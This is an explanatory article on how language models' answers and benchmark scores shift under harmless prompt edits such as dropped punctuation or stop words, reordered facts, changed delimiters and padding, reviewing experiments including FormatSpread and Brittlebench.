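# How Language Models Respond to Harmless Changes in Punctuation, Stop Words and Information Order

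## Harmless edits and how they reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. People type questions to these models with or without commas, in full sentences or in notes, and with the main fact first or last. Researchers have found that these differences alone can change the answer, even when a human reader would see the same question. This matters to anyone who relies on a single reply. It also matters for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, because a benchmark usually words each question in only one way.

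Take a short question that a nurse might type, in four versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A man of 58 has chest pain, sweating and nausea. He takes warfarin, and he smokes. Which test should he have first? |
| Without punctuation | A man of 58 has chest pain sweating and nausea He takes warfarin and he smokes Which test should he have first |
| Without stop words (common function words such as "the", "of" or "is") | Man 58 chest pain, sweating nausea. Takes warfarin, smokes. Which test first? |
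| With the facts reordered | A man of 58 takes warfarin, and he smokes. He has chest pain, sweating and nausea. Which test should he have first? |

A clinician would answer "an electrocardiogram" all four times, but a language model receives four different inputs. The missing commas and articles delay a reader by a moment at most, and the reordered version contains the same words as the original.

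### Tokens and positions

Before a language model processes text, a small program splits it into tokens. A token, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model works on the list of numbers. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* uses the example "tiktoken is great!", which one common encoding splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the same token as the word after it, and the exclamation mark is a separate token. Capitals and spaces can also change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

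These edits therefore change the clinical question more than they appear to. Removing punctuation deletes five marks, most or all of which are separate tokens. Removing stop words turns " man" in the middle of a sentence into "Man" at the start of one, which may be a different entry in the vocabulary. The edits also change token positions, which the model tracks. Deleting the comma after "pain", for example, moves every later token one position earlier.

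Tran (2026) catalogues 68 such edits in *perturber*, from IBM Research, and suggests why each might affect a model. Dropped full stops remove cues to where one thought ends, a typing error breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, and padding (characters with no content, such as spaces or quotation marks, at the start and end of a prompt) shifts every later position. These mechanisms are plausible, but Tran does not test them, and the examples in the catalogue follow no simple rule. In one example, doubled spaces raised the token count from seven to nine, and a right answer became wrong. In another, replacing "of" with "off" also made a right answer wrong, but the token count stayed at 20.

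### Attention from left to right

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises through many layers. Attention brings in information from other tokens. In most large language models, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason why putting a question before a passage often yields a different result from putting it after.

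In the original clinical question, the model forms its representation of "chest pain" before it reaches the mention of warfarin. In the reordered version, warfarin comes first, so that representation can reflect it. The last token of the prompt can draw on every fact in both versions, but the intermediate results it uses differ.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much the order of a prompt can affect accuracy. They gave 21 models, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, reading-comprehension questions made up of a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3% correct with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was close to their score with no passage at all. Ok and Lee then tested whether the models did worse because the passage-last order was unfamiliar, but five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 percentage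 points. They also tested whether the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage, but the models repeated the options at least as well as in the normal order.

BERT-type models, whose attention runs in both directions, showed almost no gap. Ok and Lee found the most direct evidence by interfering with the attention itself. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When they kept the passage last and repeated the options after it, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, roughly halved the gap, because the new tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it.

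This is good evidence that left-to-right attention causes the loss when whole parts of a prompt change places, at least in fairly small models. It is less directly relevant to the nurse's question, where two facts swap places but both still come before the question.

### From probabilities to an answer

At the end of the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If it draws at random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

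An edit to the prompt will usually change these probabilities a little, often without changing the output. Suppose the model gives "electrocardiogram" a probability of 0.90 and the next most likely option 0.04. A shift of 0.03 leaves their order unchanged, but if the probabilities were 0.41 and 0.39, the same shift could reverse it.

Evaluators turn the probabilities into a scored answer in two ways. In free generation the model writes a reply, as it would for a user, and a program or another model extracts the answer and marks it. In log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The evaluator supplies the options, computes how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable as the model's answer. For an option with several tokens, the score is a sum:

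log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Each further token lowers the sum, so evaluators often correct for the length of the option.

Multiple choice and log-likelihood scoring are popular because free text is hard to mark. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that one correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic judges of whether two wordings agree are themselves language models. But many commercial services do not release the probabilities, so outside evaluators must use free generation. This adds another source of variation, because an edit may change the format of the reply without changing the model's choice, so that the marking program misses a correct answer. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this problem, but it measures something that no user receives.

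The way a question is posed can also affect a model's score more than punctuation does. Biderman and colleagues compared two common formats for the school science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark. In one, the model completes the question with the text of an answer, and in the other, it picks a letter from a list. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with completions and 81.3% with letters, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B did worse with letters, dropping from 38.0% to 26.6%.

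### What counts as a harmless edit

A benign surface perturbation, or "perturbation" for short, is a change to the form of an input that an ordinary user could make and that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) test the second condition by requiring that the expected answer to the question stay the same and that the edit not remove information needed to answer it. They accept that a model may tokenize the two versions quite differently. Users don't care about that difference and expect the same answer.

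Deliberate attacks fall outside the definition. An attacker looks for the edit that does the most harm to a particular model, or hides an instruction in characters that a reader cannot see. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, regard the edits found by such a search as worst cases that are rare in practice. A model could handle attacks well and ordinary users' typing habits badly, or the reverse.

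Adding irrelevant content is different from editing the question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question and left the question unchanged. A changed answer is therefore little evidence of sensitivity to the question's punctuation or wording, and may have more to do with the length of the input.

Other edits change the meaning. "No chest pain, sweating since this morning" describes a man who is sweating, but without the comma it could mean that he has neither symptom. Removing "no" as a stop word would reverse the meaning of the first half, which is why Tran's stop-word edit keeps negations, question words and logical terms. It is not always easy to tell whether an edit changes the meaning, and researchers dispute how many of the edits in published tests do.

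### Accuracy drop, spread and flip

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and after an edit, 9 of the right answers become wrong and 8 of the wrong ones become right. The model now answers 79 correctly, so its accuracy drop (accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the perturbed ones) is 1 percentage point. But there are 17 flips, which are changes on a single item from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The accuracy drop can be near zero even when many answers flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the drop (9 − 8) but add up in the number of flips (9 + 8).

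Spread is the best accuracy minus the worst across equivalent versions of a prompt. If a model scores 80 on the original questions, 79 without punctuation, 74 without stop words and 81 with the facts reordered, its spread is 7 points.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the flip measure to study model compression rather than harmless edits. They compressed models by storing the parameters with less precision, and found that accuracy changed by at most about 2 points while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Their count excludes changes from one wrong option to another, which would raise it by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice questions.

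Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising at first because a right answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the two leading options. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this gap averaged 0.76 for Llama 2 70B's right answers and 0.43 for its wrong ones. The wrong answers were therefore easier to change. Under one form of compression, 13.2% of them changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

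There is some evidence that this explanation also holds for prompt edits, even though compression changes the model and not the prompt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reorders the answer options and finds that flips were concentrated on items whose two leading options were close. The size of the gap separated flipping items from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker link for irrelevant content. A model's uncertainty about a question correlated at only 0.21 with the size of the later change once they measured the two on separate runs, and hardly at all with its direction.

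A model that samples its tokens at random can flip when asked the same question twice, so flips also need a baseline. Zhang and colleagues put each question to a model 20 times without the invented words and 20 times with them. They resampled the answers from the unaltered condition to estimate how much apparent change chance alone would produce, then subtracted that estimate. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but after the correction the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 26.2 points on average. Tran also found that gains and losses largely cancelled out, with a much smaller edit. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", barely changed the accuracy of any model tested on ARC-Challenge, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

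### From BERT to current models

Language models were sensitive to harmless edits before today's chatbots. Moradi and Samwald tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers trained further for each task. When they deleted one word from each question in a classification task, and checked by hand that the label still fitted, BERT's score fell from 90.4 to 75.1. Shuffling a few neighbouring words instead lowered it to 74.5, though they did not check those samples by hand, and many shuffled questions may have stopped making sense. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so left-to-right attention cannot be the only cause of this sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues argue that larger models do not outgrow the problem, and find that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 lose accuracy much as smaller models do. Other results are more favourable to scale. *One Bias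 Score, Two Factors* found that more accurate models changed their answers far less when the options were reordered, and GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that Zhang and colleagues ran without reasoning. GPT-5.5 still lost between 4 and 12 points on its worst-affected tenth of questions, depending on the benchmark.

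## Separators and spacing: the prompt-format experiments

Evaluators usually put an instruction and a few worked examples before a benchmark question, and they label the parts with words such as "Question" and "Answer". They must also choose whether a colon or a dash follows each label, whether the labels are in capitals, and what separates the examples. Research papers seldom report these choices, on the assumption that they make little difference. Two experiments tested that assumption. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the whole layout of the prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between the worked examples.

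### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues needed many prompt formats that all mean the same thing and that an ordinary person might write. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for assembling prompts from interchangeable parts. The basic unit, a field, consists of a label, a separator and a slot for text, as in "Passage: [text]". The rules join fields with a connector, such as a line break, and number the options in a list.

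| Part of the format | Some of the permitted values |
|---|---|
| Separator between label and text | space, colon, double colon, dash, tab, line break |
| Connector between fields | space, comma, full stop, line break, semicolon and line break |
| Casing of the label | Passage, PASSAGE, passage |
| Numbering of options | 1, A, a, I, i |
| Marks around the number | (A), A), A., [A] |

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields and labels in the same order and differ only in these values. Other rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break after each label when the fields themselves share a line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction's wording changes to match. Sclar and colleagues also kept the worked examples and their order the same for each task, so that only the format could affect the result.

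In one task, the model reads a short passage and decides whether it concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. The two formats below differ only in whether a colon or a space follows each label.

| | With colons | With spaces |
|---|---|---|
| First line | passage:[text] | passage [text] |
| Second line | answer: | answer |
| Accuracy | 4.3% | 82.6% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong labels rather than just leaving it unsure. These figures come from log-likelihood scoring. When the model had to write out its answer, the version with colons did better.

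### Finding the best and worst format on a fixed budget

To measure the spread exactly, an evaluator would have to test every format on every question. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, that takes 320,000 evaluations for one model on one task, and Sclar and colleagues had 53 tasks. Dividing a smaller number of evaluations equally among the formats doesn't work well either. With 40,000 evaluations, each format gets 125 questions, and a score of about 60% on 125 questions has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. Most of those evaluations would also go to middling formats, which don't affect the spread.

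Another shortcut would be to start from one format and improve it one change at a time. Sclar and colleagues tested this by sampling chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about 33% of the chains, the rate expected if the three scores were in random order. So when one change improves accuracy, that is no reason to expect the next change to improve it too.

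Their algorithm, FormatSpread, instead treats the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull next. Here each format is an arm, a pull is a test on a small batch of new questions, and the payout is the number of right answers. FormatSpread chooses the arm by Thompson sampling.

1. Each format starts with a Beta distribution, a curve that describes how likely each possible accuracy is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). FormatSpread sets β to 5 and chooses α so that the mean equals the accuracy of the task's original format, which is the only information available at the start.
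2. The algorithm draws one random accuracy from each format's curve and tests the format with the highest draw on the next batch.
3. It adds the number of right answers to that format's α and the number of wrong answers to its β. It then returns to step 2, until it has used half the budget.
4. It spends the other half looking for the worst format in the same way, but now tests the format with the lowest draw. All the results from the first half still count.

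Suppose the original format scores 60%, so every format starts with α = 7.5 and β = 5. One format then gets 15 of 20 questions right, which gives it α = 22.5, β = 10 and a mean of 69%. Another gets 8 of 20 right, and its mean falls to 48%. The better format will now produce the highest draw more often, so it will be tested more. An untested format keeps its wide curve and can still produce a high draw, and a format that scored low in its first batch by chance can recover.

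With 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling found a best and a worst format whose true difference was within 1 point of the full spread. Dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points. Upper Confidence Bound, another bandit method, which always tests the format with the highest plausible accuracy, came within 11 points. FormatSpread needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. Running it on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

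### Spreads in the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Falcon 7B, and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. The tasks were classification and multiple choice, with one or five worked examples. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. The spread persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions).

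With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. On the worst task, the spread was 87.6 points for Llama and 56.2 for GPT-3.5. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-3.5 wrote its answers while Llama's came from log-likelihood scoring. But written answers usually gave larger spreads in the other models, so GPT-3.5 was probably the steadier model.

A spread can only grow as an evaluator tries more formats, so spreads from experiments with different numbers of formats are hard to compare. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. Spreads also overstate the difference one person is likely to notice. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of Llama 2 7B's accuracy was about 4 points on the median task, and under log-likelihood scoring only 11% of single changes moved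 accuracy by 5 points or more. The grammar also includes some values that few people would type, such as the double colon, but Sclar and colleagues also report large spreads without the odd combinations.

Even moderate differences can make comparisons between two models misleading. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one model beat another by at least 2 points and switched both to a different format. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, the order reversed by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both the original result and the reversed one were statistically significant. A significance test on a single format would not have revealed this problem, because it accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of format.

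### One character between the examples

Su and colleagues changed far less of the prompt, varying only the delimiter between examples. They tried 30 delimiters: 29 punctuation marks and symbols, and the line break. Nothing else separated the examples, so with "#" the answer to one example and the next question were on the same line. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The table gives the spread in points for the four open-weight models.

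| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Su and colleagues conclude that scale does not reduce the spread, citing CommonsenseQA, where the larger Llama had a wider spread than the 8-billion-parameter version. But on the other two benchmarks, the larger model's spread was narrower. Adding more worked examples did not reliably reduce the spread either. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' queries into categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

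Some of the large spreads come from one or two delimiters. Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the delimiters, and 65.0% with the question mark. GPT-4o, which Su and colleagues tested only on MMLU, had the largest spread, 45.6 points. But 28 of its 30 scores lay between 61.0% and 78.6%, and the other two were 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon. GPT-4o had to write its answers, and the usual program for extracting them failed, so some of the spread may come from marking errors.

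The prompts also seem to have been poor for some models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.0% on MMLU with its best delimiter, but *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), a study of synonyms and sentence structure, reports 62.8% for the same model even without worked examples. Su and colleagues say they wanted a consistent set-up rather than the highest scores, which is reasonable, but their spreads may therefore be larger than a developer would find after adjusting the rest of the prompt.

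The full MMLU results support only a weaker version of the paper's most striking claim, that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. When the three smaller models all use the same delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters and Gemma with the other five, so Llama 3.1 8B never leads. Llama can come first only if it gets a favourable delimiter and its rivals get unfavourable ones. That could happen in practice, since developers often choose their own prompts when they publish results, but it is a different problem from a ranking that changes when all the models are tested under the same conditions.

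### Whether some formats are simply better

A natural explanation is that some formats are clearer than others. If so, a format that helps one model should also help another, and everyone could solve the problem by adopting the clearest one.

Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats across models to test whether the better format for one model was also better for another. When one format beat another for Llama 2 7B, it also did so for Llama 2 13B in 57.5% of cases and for Falcon 7B in 55.9%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even for Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format was better in only 61.1% of pairs.

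The single-delimiter results show more agreement, but it has limits. These are MMLU scores for six of the delimiters.

| Delimiter | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ! | 48.0 | 65.0 | 60.2 | 80.2 | 61.0 |
| line break | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 80.1 | 67.1 |
| , | 41.2 | 54.8 | 45.3 | 73.0 | 69.3 |
| @ | 41.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| # | 38.8 | 41.5 | 49.2 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
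| ? | 34.1 | 43.9 | 30.8 | 66.3 | 33.0 |

It seems easier to find a delimiter to avoid than one that suits every model. The exclamation mark was the best of the 30 delimiters for three of the open-weight models and second best for the fourth. Su and colleagues recommend it and the line break, but the exclamation mark was third worst for GPT-4o. The question mark did badly almost everywhere, perhaps because it already marks the end of each item in a list of questions.

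A good format may not carry over to another task, even for the same model. The dollar sign gave Qwen its best score on ARC-Challenge and its worst on MMLU, although all the ARC-Challenge scores were within 2 points of each other. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found a clearer case in *State of What Art?*, where they asked GPT-3.5 in two ways which of two words is longer. Putting quotation marks around the words raised accuracy from 4% to 70% when the prompt began "Compare the length of", but lowered it from 55% to 24% when the prompt asked which word "has a greater number of letters". The researchers chose these examples for their large effects, which are not typical. When a colon replaced another punctuation mark in an instruction, the average change was 7 points or less for 15 of their 16 open-weight models.

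The same holds for larger differences in layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of four common document formats (plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML) on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best throughout, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to the choice than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. Clarity to a human reader is therefore at most a small part of the explanation. The interaction between format, model and task matters more, and so far evaluators can discover it only by testing.

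### Attention to the right example

Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt had used from Llama 2 7B's internal representation at the end of the prompt. It was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed. Tasks whose formats were easier to identify using a very compressed version of that representation also tended to have larger spreads, with a correlation of 0.42.

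Su and colleagues looked for a more specific mechanism, using a task in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model must look up the value of one key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They also measured how strongly the model relied on the key it needed compared with the other keys, and the score for the right key was 25% higher with a line break as the delimiter than with a space. They conclude that a good delimiter steers attention towards the relevant example.

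This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Their method, feature ablation, removes parts of the input in turn and records how much the output changes, so it measures a token's influence on the answer, not attention weights. A model that answers correctly must have used the right key somehow, so the higher score could be another sign of the better accuracy rather than its cause. The comparison also covers only one model, two delimiters and an artificial task.

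### Naming the delimiter in the prompt

As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose adding one line at the top of the prompt to tell the model that the examples are "separated by" a given character. Averaged over the 30 delimiters, accuracy rose for all three models they tried and on all three benchmarks. On MMLU, Qwen gained 14.2 points and the two Llama models just under 3 each. On CommonsenseQA, both Llama models gained more than 25 points.

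Higher accuracy did not always come with lower sensitivity to the delimiter. The spread narrowed in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and widened in four. For Llama 3.1 70B on CommonsenseQA, it fell from 40.0 points to 17.9. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark, average accuracy almost doubled, from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the spread grew from 29.1 points to 46.4 because some delimiters gained far more than others. The extra line adds little to the prompt and is worth including, but the choice of delimiter still matters.

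They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a public set of instructions, once normally and once with randomly varied delimiters, and report that the variation did not help. But there was little left to improve, since after the normal training the model's MMLU scores with all 30 delimiters lay between 57.0% and 58.1%. The published results cover only the two trained versions, so it is unclear whether the training made the model this steady or it already was. Either way, a spread of about 1 point in a small model counts against the idea that sensitivity to delimiters is unavoidable.

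### Reporting results over many prompts

If no format is best for every model, a benchmark that uses one prompt will favour some models over others by accident. Mizrahi and colleagues make the fullest case for using many prompts. They generated an average of more than 200 rewordings of the instruction for each of 25 tasks and checked them by hand. They added 14 tasks with instructions that people had written, and tested 20 models in all, 16 of them open-weight. Most of their changes go beyond punctuation, but the argument applies equally to formats.

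To see whether different instructions rank the models in the same order, they used a statistic called Kendall's W:

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of instructions and n the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across all the instructions and the average total. W is 1 when every instruction gives the same ranking, because the totals are then far apart, and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common, because the totals are then nearly equal. On the 25 tasks with generated instructions, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.87, and only two tasks showed strong agreement. In one case, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with a paraphrase of it.

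Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who needs it. Someone building a product around one fixed prompt should look at a model's maximum accuracy over all the prompts, and confirm it on fresh questions. A developer announcing a new model should report the average. For a service with many different uses, they propose a combined score:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

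On a rhyming task, for example, Falcon 7B reached 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged only 0.17, for a combined score of 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. Its maximum score tied for first place, but a user who did not know the best instruction would have had little reason to choose the model.

Using 200 prompts instead of one could require 200 times as many evaluations. Mizrahi and colleagues reduced this number for OpenAI's models by giving each question one randomly chosen instruction, and repeating the whole run 20 times to estimate the average score. The benchmark's original instruction scored higher than that estimate in 72.5% of cases, so testing with only that instruction usually made these models look better than they would with other wordings. They also found that researchers could skip checking the rewordings by hand, because including the faulty ones hardly changed the rankings.

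Sclar and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers report a range of results across formats, but they accept that one format is enough for someone who controls the prompt and only needs it to work. Testing many prompts is most justified when comparing models or predicting how a model will perform for people who write prompts in their own way.

### Newer models

The two main experiments provide little evidence about current systems, since GPT-4o was already more than a year old when Su and colleagues published their results. Later tests of related changes suggest that the strongest models are less affected. When Romanou and colleagues added padding to prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points and GPT-5 lost 0.8, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares five ways of marking off the segments of a prompt and reports spreads of 2.6 points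 for Gemma 4 31B and 3.7 for Qwen 3.6 27B. These figures are not direct evidence of progress since Llama 2, because the paper tested only five formats, rather than 30 or 320, and also restricted which parts of the prompt the models attended to. Still, the spreads are far smaller than the double-digit ones that were common in the earlier experiments.

*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added different spaces and line breaks to the end of programming problems. A model with 7 billion parameters solved up to 34% of the problems with some endings and almost none with two others, one of which was just two line breaks. This is probably because of how code is split into tokens. One token often covers a line break and the spaces after it, so a prompt that ends in the middle of such a sequence leaves the model at a point it has rarely seen in training.

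*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, using five prompt templates meant to change only the format of the reply. Some models were much more sensitive to the template than others, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether a program could read the answer.

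## Dropped stop words and stray characters: the Brittlebench experiments

The separator experiments changed only the layout around a question. In Brittlebench, a project at Meta, Romanou and colleagues edited the questions themselves. They misspelled words, deleted stop words, inserted stray spaces and padded the prompts with stray characters, then compared each model's accuracy on the edited and original text. They tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

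The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (math word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

The paper's headline figure, the largest loss, rose from about 12 points in an earlier version to about 21 in the October 2026 version. Tran still cites the earlier figure. A change in scoring probably explains much of the difference. Romanou and colleagues first used log-likelihood scoring for the open-weight models. In the later version, the models can write out their reasoning before they give a letter inside a tag, and a program extracts the letter. Qwen3 32B's score on the unedited questions rose from 54.8% to 81.5% between the two versions, possibly because of this change.

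The results for Claude and GPT-5 did not change between versions. Both had to reply with only the answer letter, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to minimal. On the unedited questions, Claude scored 78.6% and GPT-5 74.0%. Both scored below Qwen3 32B, but this ranking reflects the test conditions more than the models themselves. Comparisons within the two commercial models or within the six open-weight models are safer than comparisons between the two groups.

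### Fifteen edits and their default strength

Brittlebench has fifteen perturbations in four groups.

| Group | Perturbation | Default strength |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos | 50% chance for each word |
| Word-level | Stop words dropped | fixed |
| Word-level | Spaces around punctuation | fixed |
| Word-level | Runs of spaces | 10% chance after a character, 1 to 10 spaces each |
| Word-level | Words merged, words split | 30% chance for each word |
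| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 5 characters at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | fixed |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording | GPT-4o writes the new version |

The augmentation group adds content to the prompt, so its edits are borderline harmless. The word-level and padding groups are closest to what a careless typist or a faulty program might produce, but some of their default settings are severe.

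For typos, Brittlebench uses AugLy, a software library that mixes common misspellings, slips to a neighbouring key, and missing, added, substituted or swapped letters. AugLy alters 30% of the words by default, but Brittlebench raises this to 50%. At that rate, the nurse's question might read: "A mna of 58 has chets pain, sweatign and nausae. He taeks warfrain, adn he smoeks. Whihc test shuold he have firts?" A reader can still understand it, but few people would send a question with this many typos. The runs of spaces are at least as severe. A question of 100 characters would gain about ten gaps and some 50 extra spaces.

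Romanou and colleagues prevented the typos from altering equations. They also checked samples of the riskiest edits and found that nearly all the questions kept their meaning.

### Accuracy lost to each edit

The table gives the accuracy drop in points, averaged over the six benchmarks, for five of the eight models. The prompts contained no worked examples. A negative number means accuracy rose.

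| Perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 | 9.32 |
| Stop words dropped | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.99 | 6.15 |
| Runs of spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 5.49 | 9.42 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 2.45 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 2.38 | 6.28 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 1.10 |
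| Quotation-mark padding | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Space padding | −1.46 | −0.83 | 5.41 | 3.16 | 3.56 |
| Line-break padding | −1.00 | 0.11 | 1.97 | −0.33 | 3.29 |

Dropping stop words lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Claude lost the least, 4.56 points, and GPT-5 the most, 8.34. For most models, the drop was not far from that caused by misspelling half the words, even though text without stop words looks much tidier. Dropping stop words may hurt because some of them carry information. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a question about quantities can become ambiguous without "of" or "to".

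Spaces around punctuation made almost no difference, except to GPT-5. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found a similar result on a different task. It tested 41 models on sorting short requests to a digital assistant by purpose. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, removing punctuation had a negligible effect, putting everything in lower case had none, and typos did the most damage. Punctuation inside a short question therefore seems to matter much less than the delimiter between worked examples. This may not hold for longer texts, where there is more for punctuation to organise.

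Padding affected the open-weight models far more than the commercial ones. Five quotation marks at each end of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. That is below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four options, so part of the loss may come from replies in which the program could not find an answer letter. Qwen3 8B lost 16.5 points to the same edit, but the smaller Qwen3 4B lost only 7.2. Dropping stop words, by contrast, hurt the larger Qwen models less, with the loss shrinking from 6.8 points at 4 billion parameters to 5.1 at 32 billion. But both 70-billion-parameter Llama models lost slightly more than the 8-billion one.

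Romanou and colleagues also tested the open-weight models with worked examples in the prompt. The examples reduced the damage from typos for all three Llama models, but Qwen3 32B lost 18.3 points to typos with examples, compared with 7.5 without examples. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points, which is the largest drop for any single edit on the multiple-choice questions and exceeds the paper's headline figure.

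Rewording the questions did little harm. Without worked examples, none of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered the scores of Claude or the Qwen models by more than 1.2 points, and all three raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewording may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Kostić and colleagues found that changes in vocabulary substantially reduced performance in nearly all the models and tasks they tested, so whether rewording is harmful may depend on who or what does it.

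Ten of the fifteen edits lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including edits as different as spaces around punctuation, a persona and a free paraphrase. The three kinds of padding lowered it by less than 1 point, and only typos and dropped stop words lowered it by more than 6. It would be surprising if ten unrelated edits all did about the same damage. Something else may have differed between the run on the original questions and most of the later runs, such as how the program handled the replies. If so, about 4 points of each drop may have nothing to do with the edit, and GPT-5 would be about as sensitive to missing stop words as Claude. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this, but they are a reason not to treat GPT-5 as the more fragile of the two.

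### Worst cases, averages and confidence intervals

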